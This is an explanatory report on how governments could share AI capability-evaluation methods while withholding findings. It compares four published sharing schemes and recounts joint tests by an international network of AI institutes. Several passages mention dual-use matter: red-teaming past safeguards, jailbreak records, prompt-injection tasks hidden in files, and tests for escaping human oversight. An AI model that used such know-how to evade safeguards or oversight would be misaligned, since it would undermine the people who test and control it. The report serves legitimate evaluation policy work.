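# Sharing AI evaluation methods while withholding findings about dangerous capabilities

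## What an AI capability evaluation consists of

An AI capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Companies and governments run such tests for many reasons, some as ordinary as choosing a customer service chatbot. This report concerns tests for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Rival states have some interest in each other's tests being good, because a government that knows a model is dangerous is less likely to release it. They also have reasons to keep their results to themselves. The US-China dialogue on AI in 2026 has made it a practical question whether two rivals can share how they test AI models without sharing what they find.

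Sharing an evaluation's method while withholding its findings depends on separating the two, which usually appear in the same document. The *method* is how someone designs, runs, scores and analyses a test, apart from what it shows about any one model. A *finding* is what the test shows about a particular model, such as a score, a completed attack or a crossed threshold.

The US government's AI tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the UK's science and technology department that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Since November 2024, the Network for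 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, or NAAIMES) has brought together ten members to work out common ways of testing. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union, but not China.

### Kinds of test

The simplest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets a tester compare many models on the same tasks. The data company Scale AI recently published one called DualChem through a partnership with the US centre. It should help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

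A cyber range is a simulated computer network. The model has to carry out an attack on it from beginning to end, whereas a benchmark question might test one isolated skill. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used two ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

Red-teaming means attacking the model, usually to find ways past its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests). So a red team mostly learns how well the safeguards resist attack, rather than what the model could do without them.

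An uplift study compares a group of people who attempt a task with the model's help to a group who attempt it with, for example, only an internet search. The difference between the groups is the uplift. Practice in these studies is still unsettled. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the US centre was seeking public comment on a draft guide. About two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) had reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it still released at least one document about method.

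### One evaluation, part by part

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published the results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models are OpenAI's.

An evaluation like this starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Here the concern is that a model could break into a reasonably secure network without human help. The designers then create tasks to test for that ability. UK AISI built its recent ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. It gave Zero Energy stronger security controls than an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. It also did not deliberately build a way into Zero Energy.

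The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get a model to do as much as it can. In this case UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.

Scoring turns the record of an attempt into a number, which can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in five. Averaged over single attempts, it scores 20%. If the rule counts the task as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the model's chance of credit is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Where answers have no single correct form, a grader, often another language model, applies a written rubric. The Network's guide for outside testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), asks them to check a language model grader against human judgements on a sample of answers. Evaluators then calculate a margin of error for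 the score.

Everything up to this point is more or less method. The findings are the score and the judgement of risk that follows from it. In this case, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The NCSC made the judgement of risk in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Such a judgement depends not only on the score but also on who can get hold of the model, whether its safeguards hold, and how real networks compare with the simulated one.

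Method and findings are mixed mostly in elicitation. A general procedure for finding good prompts is part of the method. But NAAIMES also asks testers to record every setting they tried, what they changed and how the change affected the results, and that log contains many findings about one model. Anyone who wants to share the procedure without the findings has to remove the log first.

Many evaluation methods are already public. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page offers a protocol for elicitation experiments and a statistical framework for checking automated graders, both from July 2025. The US centre published its own draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until the end of March 2026. Anyone can read these, including people in Beijing. It is harder to decide whether to share what testers know but have not published.

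### Why the effort matters

The same model scores differently on a test depending on elicitation, meaning how the tester tries to draw out its capabilities. The tester chooses the prompts, the tools, the fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples) and the computing time, so a score does not measure a fixed level of capability in the model.

A clumsy prompt makes a model look weaker than it is, but a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may have fitted it to those particular questions, in which case the gain disappears on new ones. NAAIMES suggests dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap: two to five questions for trying things out by hand, about 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the final run.

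Computing time is the easiest of these choices to quantify. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models at a range of budgets, counted in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. One measure was the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On narrow cyber tasks, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, and the same model had a horizon of about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

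A low token cap lowers scores most on long tasks. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as a power of the time a human takes to do the task, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. A failure on a long task may therefore only mean that the tester stopped the agent too early. For this reason, the institute wants evaluators to report a curve of performance against token budget. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the score is a lower bound on the agent's capability.

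*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on its two ranges grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase produced about the same further gain, with no plateau observed. On health questions, however, UK AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. This may be because a model can run its own code to see whether it works but has no such check on medical advice.

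A score therefore depends on the effort put into eliciting it. If a government shares a result of "40 minutes" without the token budget, the figure is close to meaningless, and the other side will be off by a factor of six if it assumes a more generous test. Explaining elicitation methods well also carries a risk, even if the government keeps every score secret, because it shows a rival how to get more out of the rival's own models.

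### Eighty-three out of a hundred

Statistics is the part of an evaluation where method and finding come apart most cleanly. Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. What people usually want to know is how it would do on other questions of the same sort, and the 100 are only a sample of those. Canada's industry department, ISED, works with this case in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a contribution to a series by Network members, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. (A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time.)

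ISED names no formula, but the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and appears in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, reproduces its figures:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of correct answers (0.83), n is the number of questions (100), and z is the value for 95% confidence (1.96).

- z² is 3.84, so z²/2n is 0.0192, and the first two terms on top add up to 0.8492.
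- Under the root, 0.83 × 0.17 / 100 gives 0.001411 and z²/4n² gives 0.000096. Their sum is 0.001507, its square root is 0.0388, and 1.96 times that is 0.0761.
- The bottom of the fraction is 1.0384.
- The lower limit is (0.8492 − 0.0761) / 1.0384 = 0.7445, and the upper limit is (0.8492 + 0.0761) / 1.0384 = 0.8911.

The more common formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), gives 76% to 90% instead. NIST prefers Wilson's formula, partly because the common one can give a lower limit below zero.

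If a second model scores 87, its Wilson interval runs from 79% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's. ISED uses the same pair of scores to warn that there may be no statistical reason to call either model better. The warning applies to performance on similar questions in general, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls *generalized accuracy*. The paper distinguishes this from *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in the set. Intervals for benchmark accuracy are narrower because they don't account for which questions happened to be included. Two models can therefore differ reliably on a benchmark even when the evidence doesn't show whether they differ on the wider skill.

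The formula contains no information about any model. NIST's handbook presents it as a way to estimate the share of defective items in a manufacturing process, and a Chinese laboratory could use it without learning anything about an American system. But if the 83 were identified as a named, unreleased model's result on a test of weapons chemistry, a government might well classify it.

### What sharing can give away

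*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Evaluation methods and findings can both pose this risk. A set of test questions with detailed answers about making weapons is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A report that a model broke into a secure network looks more like an idea hazard, because showing that something is possible, even without details, can encourage others to attempt it. Bostrom also describes a signaling hazard, where the act of communicating reveals a hidden quality of the sender.

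For rival states, the most useful account is *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), which examines what American and Chinese experts could safely discuss in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks without government negotiators. It distinguishes two harms. *Proliferation* is the spread of know-how for building AI systems with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capability. *Unintended capabilities disclosure* happens when a rival learns a country's level of such capability against its government's wishes.

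Guest and Williams give three reasons why the second one would hurt. A rival that knows a country's strengths can plan around them, for example by spending more on sophisticated cyberattacks once the country's lead in AI-driven cyber defence is widely known. A rival that learns of a weakness, such as fragile AI systems in critical infrastructure, can target it. Uncertainty can also deter, so a rival that is surer of what it faces may act more boldly.

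They are more doubtful about a fourth worry, that disclosure would speed up an arms race, since formal models of such races give conflicting results. They also leave out anything a government chooses to reveal, and note that deliberate disclosure has sometimes stabilized relations between rivals. Once a company sells access to a model, a capable rival can test it directly, and UK AISI may publish the score anyway, so the case for secrecy is strongest for models that nobody outside the company has had access to.

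Withholding findings guards mainly against disclosure. It does little to prevent proliferation, which comes from sharing methods. Guest and Williams saw the difficulty in elicitation. Testing for an offensive ability often involves using prompts or fine-tuning to make the model better at showing it, and a state may not want to teach a rival how to do that. It may even prefer that the rival stay bad at measuring its own offensive systems, since the rival would then find it harder to plan how to use them.

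They therefore favoured sharing tests for abilities that would help a model escape human oversight, which a rival would struggle to use as a weapon against others. They thought even this carried a risk, because techniques for testing whether a model can act on its own may also help people build more capable agents. Sharing a method can also reveal a finding. Some testing advice is relevant only to models above a certain level of capability, so a country that offers it implies that it has such a model. This is a simple example of the mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces of information combine to reveal a sensitive fact.

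## Published schemes for sorting what evaluators may share

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's ten members met in San Diego in 2025 and agreed that evaluators should report their methods fully enough for someone else to repeat the work. They left open what to share and what to withhold, since a full account of a method can also help someone reproduce a worrying capability.

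Four published schemes sort what evaluators may share. They cover sharing with different recipients (a rival power, a group of friendly governments, the general public), which explains much of their disagreement.

### Four schemes and their intended recipients

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered four risks of cooperation between rivals, with the United States and China as their main case. Joint work could advance the most capable AI systems in general, or help one rival more than the other. It could also expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks, or give one side an opening to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both will use.

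They weighed these risks for four areas of research: verification (checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it), protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software) and evaluation. Protocols had the lowest ratings, with "minimal" for every risk. Evaluation was rated "moderate" for exposing secrets, because a test of whether an AI system can help with weapons or hacking can contain a lot of specialist knowledge, and "minimal/moderate" for the other three risks. The group therefore considers evaluation harder to cooperate on than verification or protocols. But no rating in any area is above "moderate", and they add that governments need not avoid the harder areas. They did not estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the ratings can't show whether a moderate risk is worth taking.

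Evaluation is a broad category, and some of the work in it looks much safer than the rating implies. The group suggests that rivals could cooperate on making evaluations more reliable, for instance by addressing overlap between a model's training data and the test questions. They also suggest research on the theory of evaluation, which they think is less likely to leak anything sensitive about current systems because it is more basic.

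Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers sharing with a more trusted group, the other members of the Network. Thurnherr is also one of Bucknall's co-authors, so the two schemes aren't fully independent. The scheme sorts information that would be useful to share by whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the information is a "No Brainer" and the institutes should share it by default. If either is yes, it is "High Trust" information, which they should keep from the Network but might give to a close ally. Anything less clear falls in a "Gray Area", where they decide case by case.

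Evaluation standards and test software are No Brainers, while detailed evaluation methods are in the Gray Area. Pre-release test results are High Trust until the model is released, then move to the Gray Area. Thurnherr gives first a commercial and then a geopolitical reason for restricting results before release. The commercial reason is that the institutes rely on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and a company that fears a leak to its competitors may stop cooperating.

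The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers a single subject, tests of whether AI could help someone misuse biology. The Forum is an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, and it drew up the scheme from discussions with experts. It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers:

- Evaluators can publish 11 of them, including the research question, a general description of the method, the headline findings and the study's limitations.
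- They should share four only within trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers. These are fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed analysis of the results, and "model enhancements", which is the Forum's term for elicitation.
- They should keep three private: specific vulnerabilities in a model, training data, and private test sets.

The Forum called these tiers preliminary in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists eight more issue briefs up to the end of July 2026, none of them a revised version. (What a good report on such tests should contain is a separate matter, which a reporting standard called STREAM covers.)

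The fourth scheme comes from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's post of 8 July 2026, which also supplied the example of 83 correct answers out of 100. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the post as a response to the question that the Network had left open. The post starts from maximum transparency and makes three exceptions: test sets with dangerous content, techniques from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test sets that would lose their value if developers trained on them. It also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the model's developer as audiences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar layered scheme for outside audits of AI companies, in which the public gets a redacted report and the company's board, its executives and sometimes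 a regulator get the full one.

### The schemes item by item

No two of the schemes divide up an evaluation in the same way, so some entries in this table give the nearest equivalent.

| | Bucknall and colleagues | Thurnherr | Frontier Model Forum | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Low risk, as part of the science of evaluation | No separate entry | Publish, unless the details point to a way of misusing a model | Publish, with confidence intervals |
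| Standards | Minimal risk | Share by default | No entry | Favours common but flexible report templates |
| Test software | Low risk for general packages | Share by default | No entry | Publish the scoring code or formula |
| Elicitation | Potentially sensitive | Decide case by case | Trusted networks only; experts disagree | Publish settings and prompts; limit attack techniques to trusted parties |
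| Task content | Sensitive for weapons and hacking | Decide case by case | Publish harmless examples; keep private test sets private | Describe it; withhold dangerous questions and much of any test set |
| Threat models | Sensitive if they draw on secrets such as network defences | Decide case by case (risk estimates) | Trusted networks; keep the gravest mostly private | State which risk the test addresses; no rule for full versions |
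| Scores | No rating | Hold back before release; decide case by case afterwards | Publish headline results | Report, with uncertainty and limits |
| Specific vulnerabilities | No rating | Hold back cyber incidents at AI companies; no entry for flaws in models | Private until fixed, or for a set period | Tell the developer and, where useful, trusted institutions |

The schemes mostly agree on the first three rows, though Bucknall and colleagues rated infrastructure as a moderate risk on two counts, partly because a rival could use a shared computing cluster to build something harmful. They exempt general evaluation software such as UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both of which NAAIMES recommends to outside testers.

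ISED calls for the most detail, including the equation or code behind a score, the instructions for human graders, and the prompt and version of any language model used for grading. Dangerous subjects need an exception, because a rubric that awards a mark for each correct step in growing a pathogen also lists those steps. The Forum restricts such analysis details to trusted networks, and ISED would withhold from the public any part of the scoring that could help someone misuse a model.

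Thurnherr points out that sharing can cause problems unrelated to security. Several institutes ought to scrutinise the same results and methods, and if they share so much that nobody duplicates anyone else's work, the field may become a "monoculture". An institute that has already shared its strategy with many others may also find it harder to change course. Thurnherr's framework does not account for either problem, but both apply to standards, which every scheme that covers them allows evaluators to share.

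ISED gives two reasons for withholding test questions. One is the danger of publishing questions and answers about making weapons. It suggests instead publishing an account of how the evaluators wrote and checked the questions, general data about the set, and perhaps some made-up examples. The other reason is contamination, which applies just as much to a harmless test of general knowledge. Public test sets tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. Evaluators can plant "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text that help them detect this afterwards, but ISED doubts that anyone can reliably keep public text out of training data. A developer can even train on new questions modelled on the released ones, so ISED argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test makes much difference. Contamination therefore gives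 evaluators a reason to keep test questions from their closest allies' companies as well as from a rival's.

ISED says that the features an evaluator has to withhold usually concern the design of the evaluation, and all three of its exceptions are parts of the method. The Forum's defaults similarly make headline findings public and restrict in-depth methods to trusted networks. Both schemes therefore usually advise nearly the opposite of sharing methods and withholding findings.

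I think the explanation is who they fear.

ISED and the Forum worry mainly about criminals and terrorists. Someone who wants to make a weapon can use a method, but gains little from learning that a model scored 60%. A rival government has its own weapons scientists and is more interested in the score than the method. Thurnherr, who does consider geopolitical competitors, is stricter about withholding unreleased results than methods.

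Bucknall and colleagues wrote about rivals, but their grid has no rating for evaluation scores. Their heading for sensitive information covers strategic technology other than AI, so it leaves out what Guest and Williams called unintended capabilities disclosure. A low rating in the grid is good evidence that the group expects little harm from sharing the know-how, but much weaker evidence about what a rival might learn from the results.

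### The dispute over elicitation

Elicitation techniques are the hardest to classify. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks. It helps evaluators measure what a model can do, but developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. The group therefore thinks sharing elicitation techniques could be particularly sensitive.

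They also describe a risk unrelated to prompts. A good hacking evaluation can help a developer who wants a model to be good at hacking, because it shows whether the latest version is better than the last one. Still, they expect shared elicitation techniques to improve the most advanced systems much less than developers' direct work on capabilities does.

Thurnherr's Gray Area covers complete evaluation methods, including the tasks and the techniques for drawing out dangerous capabilities. Sharing them would let more institutes run serious tests, but a leak would help malicious actors draw out the same capabilities. Thurnherr says the choice depends on each government's priorities.

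The Forum's experts disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation techniques. Many favored publication, partly because other people need the techniques to interpret or reproduce a result. Others feared that it would draw attention to dangerous capabilities and make misuse easier. The Forum widens access only when it has high confidence that doing so is safe, so this disagreement kept elicitation techniques out of the public tier.

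As a compromise, the brief suggested publishing the amount of effort, such as the hours spent, and general principles, such as giving the model tools. Its table puts even "high-level" enhancements in the trusted tier, though a footnote allows that evaluators might publish high-level principles. The compromise is useful because a score is hard to interpret without knowing the token budget behind it, and a rival would learn very little from that budget.

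Guest and Williams oppose teaching rivals how to test for offensive capabilities, but they allow an exception. Helping a rival test for such a capability might be good for national security if the rival seemed likely enough to cause an AI accident and unlikely enough to use the capability. They don't estimate how likely that situation is.

Guest and Williams do favour sharing tests of whether a model could escape human oversight. They suggest that American and Chinese experts exchange practical lessons about these tests, including unpublished ones. These could cover how to allow for later improvements in fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), and how to simulate the results of actions such as sending phishing emails so that the test harms nobody. They also suggest discussing how much access auditors need and how to reward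 them for searching thoroughly. But they warn that some methods suit only certain model architectures, so even this advice could reveal how a country builds its systems.

Since then, the Network has published a good deal of general advice on elicitation. NAAIMES tells testers to reword unclear instructions, match the format a model expects, and adjust its reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering). Its guide leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies, but it refers readers elsewhere for advice on uplift and says the Network may cover these areas later, so the omission is weak evidence that members consider them too sensitive. The guide also asks testers to record any jailbreaks they used (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and their effects. ISED would let trusted institutions see such a record but would keep the techniques from the public.

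Part of the dispute is about how much "elicitation" covers. Advice to try several prompts and allow more computing time is already public, and a capable laboratory would work it out anyway. A recipe for fine-tuning a model on virology protocols is far more dangerous. Any scheme that puts both in one class will be too strict about the first or too lax about the second. Thurnherr accepts this criticism of broad categories in general and suggests that future work split them up.

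### When the result changes the rule

The Forum marks eight of its 18 kinds of information as results-dependent, meaning evaluators may have to change the tier once they see their results. Four of the eight are normally public: the models tested, the example tasks, the method of analysis and the headline findings.

Evaluators should normally publish the name of the model they tested, so that others can interpret the results and try to repeat them. But the Forum advises against naming the model if the test shows that it has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks, because attackers would know which model to target. Evaluators can still name the model if it is already publicly available, because outside security experts may then be able to help fix the problem.

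The rule also lets evaluators share some information more widely over time. They should share a specific vulnerability only with those who need to act on it, such as the developer or a national security agency, until the developer has fixed it or a set period has passed (the Forum suggests 12 months as an example). Before then, they can tell a trusted network that *some* model is exploitable, without revealing which model or how.

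If a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capability, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. A serious enough finding can therefore lead them to withhold parts of the method as well. This is awkward for two governments that want to agree beforehand on what they will exchange. Either could promise to share its example tasks and methods of analysis, but under the Forum's rule it wouldn't know whether it could keep the promise until it had run the test. The other government couldn't check whether an exception was justified, though the omission would itself suggest that the model had crossed a threshold.

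In the opposite case, a developer makes an inability claim, arguing that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous capability. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness about the whole evaluation in this case. They argue that the details should be less hazardous if the evaluators looked for the capability and did not find it. Outsiders also need those details to judge whether the evaluators looked hard enough, since a careless test could miss the capability.

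The second reason is more convincing. A technique that fails to get useful weapons advice out of this year's model may work on next year's, so a harmless result now does not mean the method will stay harmless. The argument also changes between rivals. A company reassures the public by showing that its model can't help with a biological weapon, but a government that shows its best model can't break into a defended network reveals a weakness to its rival and gives up some of the uncertainty that Guest and Williams thought could deter an attack.

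### Who counts as trusted

The Forum and ISED both rely on a middle group of recipients, who may see more than the public but less than the developer. Commercial competitors have set up a channel of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement covers some of the firms' most sensitive findings, since the Forum put specific vulnerabilities in its most private tier that same month.

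Rival governments have no such group. Thurnherr would not share High Trust information even with the Network as a whole, and China isn't a member. A government that won't treat its rival as a trusted recipient has to make each item in the middle tier either public or private. In the Forum's scheme, that tier contains full threat models, in-depth methods, detailed analysis and elicitation, the information a tester would most need to repeat someone else's evaluation.

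## Joint testing by the international network of AI institutes

Friendly governments have a trusted group of this kind, since ISED counts the Network's members among its trusted recipients. The members have run joint tests since late 2024, and their reports show how much they had to exchange before their results agreed.

The group first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It later dropped "safety" from its name and now focuses on the science of measurement. The United Kingdom is its coordinator for 2026. The network ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, and the members published less about the models each time.

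| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | Nine members (all but the US) | Nine members (all but the US) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, unnamed |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
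| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Varied | Prompts, output limits, software | Language, hosting | Language, temperature, token limits, prompts, tools |
| Scores | Under the model's name | As "Model A" and "Model B" | Under letters only |

### A five-point gap in school maths

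The pilot ran on two free programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese AI company of that name). Both send test questions to a model, score its answers and keep a log. Programs like these also encourage common practices. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for people who write tests in Inspect, says that a test should report at least an average and its standard error.

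The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes wanted to learn about testing together rather than produce new results. They chose public benchmarks although they knew some were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

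One of these was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how much text they let the model write and how their software extracted the final answer. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

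Written summaries of the method would probably not have revealed this fault, because the three teams' summaries would have looked almost the same. The teams found it by sharing transcripts of the model's output. On a test of weapons knowledge, such transcripts would be among the most sensitive findings. Two rivals could still copy the pilot's approach by debugging their software together on harmless questions and an open model, then running the sensitive test separately.

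That would not remove differences in effort. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the US team spent extra time improving its prompts and had the model reason step by step. It got an F1 score of 82.7, while Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. F1 combines how much of an answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. The gap did not come from a bug that could be fixed, so the institutes reported the range of scores across prompting strategies.

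The US institute also ran a multilingual benchmark, on which the model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the institute had supplied the worked examples in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, whom a network of ten governments can supply more easily than any one institute.

### Ten languages and a lenient grader

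Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also hold in nine other languages, from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave a first account, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. Network members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests, a third language model graded the answers, and people at the institutes graded them again.

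The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than about 5% in English. Most often, they disagreed because the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning. Checking the grader only in English would have made it seem more reliable than it was in other languages.

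Translating the prompts caused problems that a grader couldn't fix. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The team recommended considering local law and culture when choosing prompts.

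On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's. Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't say which is Model A. Their only explanation is that the test results "are not the primary focus". Both models are open-weight and the prompts are in Moonshot's public repository. A determined outsider could therefore repeat the test and identify each model, so the anonymity looks more like a courtesy to the developers than a security measure.

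### What the agent exercise varied

The last of the three exercises tested agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced the results to coincide with a Network meeting in Vancouver. This time the members didn't name any of the models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that, because agent testing is so new, "test results and model capabilities are not the primary focus". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim as "improving testing methods, not ranking models", and neither source mentions secrecy.

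Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request that led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and Model B in about 23%. The two automated graders disagreed with people more often than the grader in the language exercise had, by 15–36% and 23–41% depending on the language, though the models and tasks also differed.

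The Farsi results show why a safety score needs interpretation. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected that the models were worse at following any instructions in Farsi, since the models' tools also failed more often in Farsi. If so, the models will become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

The UK led the cyber tests and ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two open-weight models, E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. Each model got ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

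Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, compared with 19% for Model F. But doubling the limit to 5 million tokens brought almost no further successes, and both models made most of their gains before 1 million tokens. Model E was repeating itself, while Model F tended to give up.

Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might behave differently, and UK AISI's later work on token budgets showed that they did. The exercise's general advice, to set the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, still holds. But to follow it, a tester needs a finding about a comparable model, namely where that point lies.

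Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many distinct tool calls on Intercode, and its average score fell by 39%. In their closing recommendations, Seah and colleagues attribute this decline to Model F, which contradicts their own statistical analysis. Outsiders can't easily settle this by repeating the test because they don't know for certain what the models were, though they could probably narrow it down using the sampling settings the report gives for Model F. In the fraud and leak tests, South Korea varied the temperature and found no significant effect on Model A's safety.

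Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The models might have failed many of those tasks anyway, but a tester who looked only at the final scores would have attributed every failure to the models.

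Singapore and South Korea followed this up with their own joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the test. A later account (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) traces the idea to the agent exercise, where agents had mishandled such data even on innocent tasks.

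### The guidance that followed

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. Several of the points correspond to problems in the exercises. Among these, UK AISI lists reading transcripts for faults and testing in several languages. The members also agreed that evaluators should report each test separately, along with the elicitation they used, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand.

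By then the US centre had released its draft guide to benchmark tests, known as NIST AI 800-2. NIST divides it into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's best practices, which it completed in July 2026, build on this draft. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report:

- what they set out to measure, and the uncertainty in the result
- the model's reasoning effort, and any remarks it made that showed it knew it was in a test

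They should also record which company's servers ran the model and whether its safeguards were on, and keep complete logs, including those of any automated grader.

NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide, but one of the guide's checks relies on other people's findings. A faulty server can make a model perform worse than it should, so the guide advises testers to compare their early results with scores published by the developer or other evaluators, and to investigate any large difference. An unreleased model may have no published scores for comparison.

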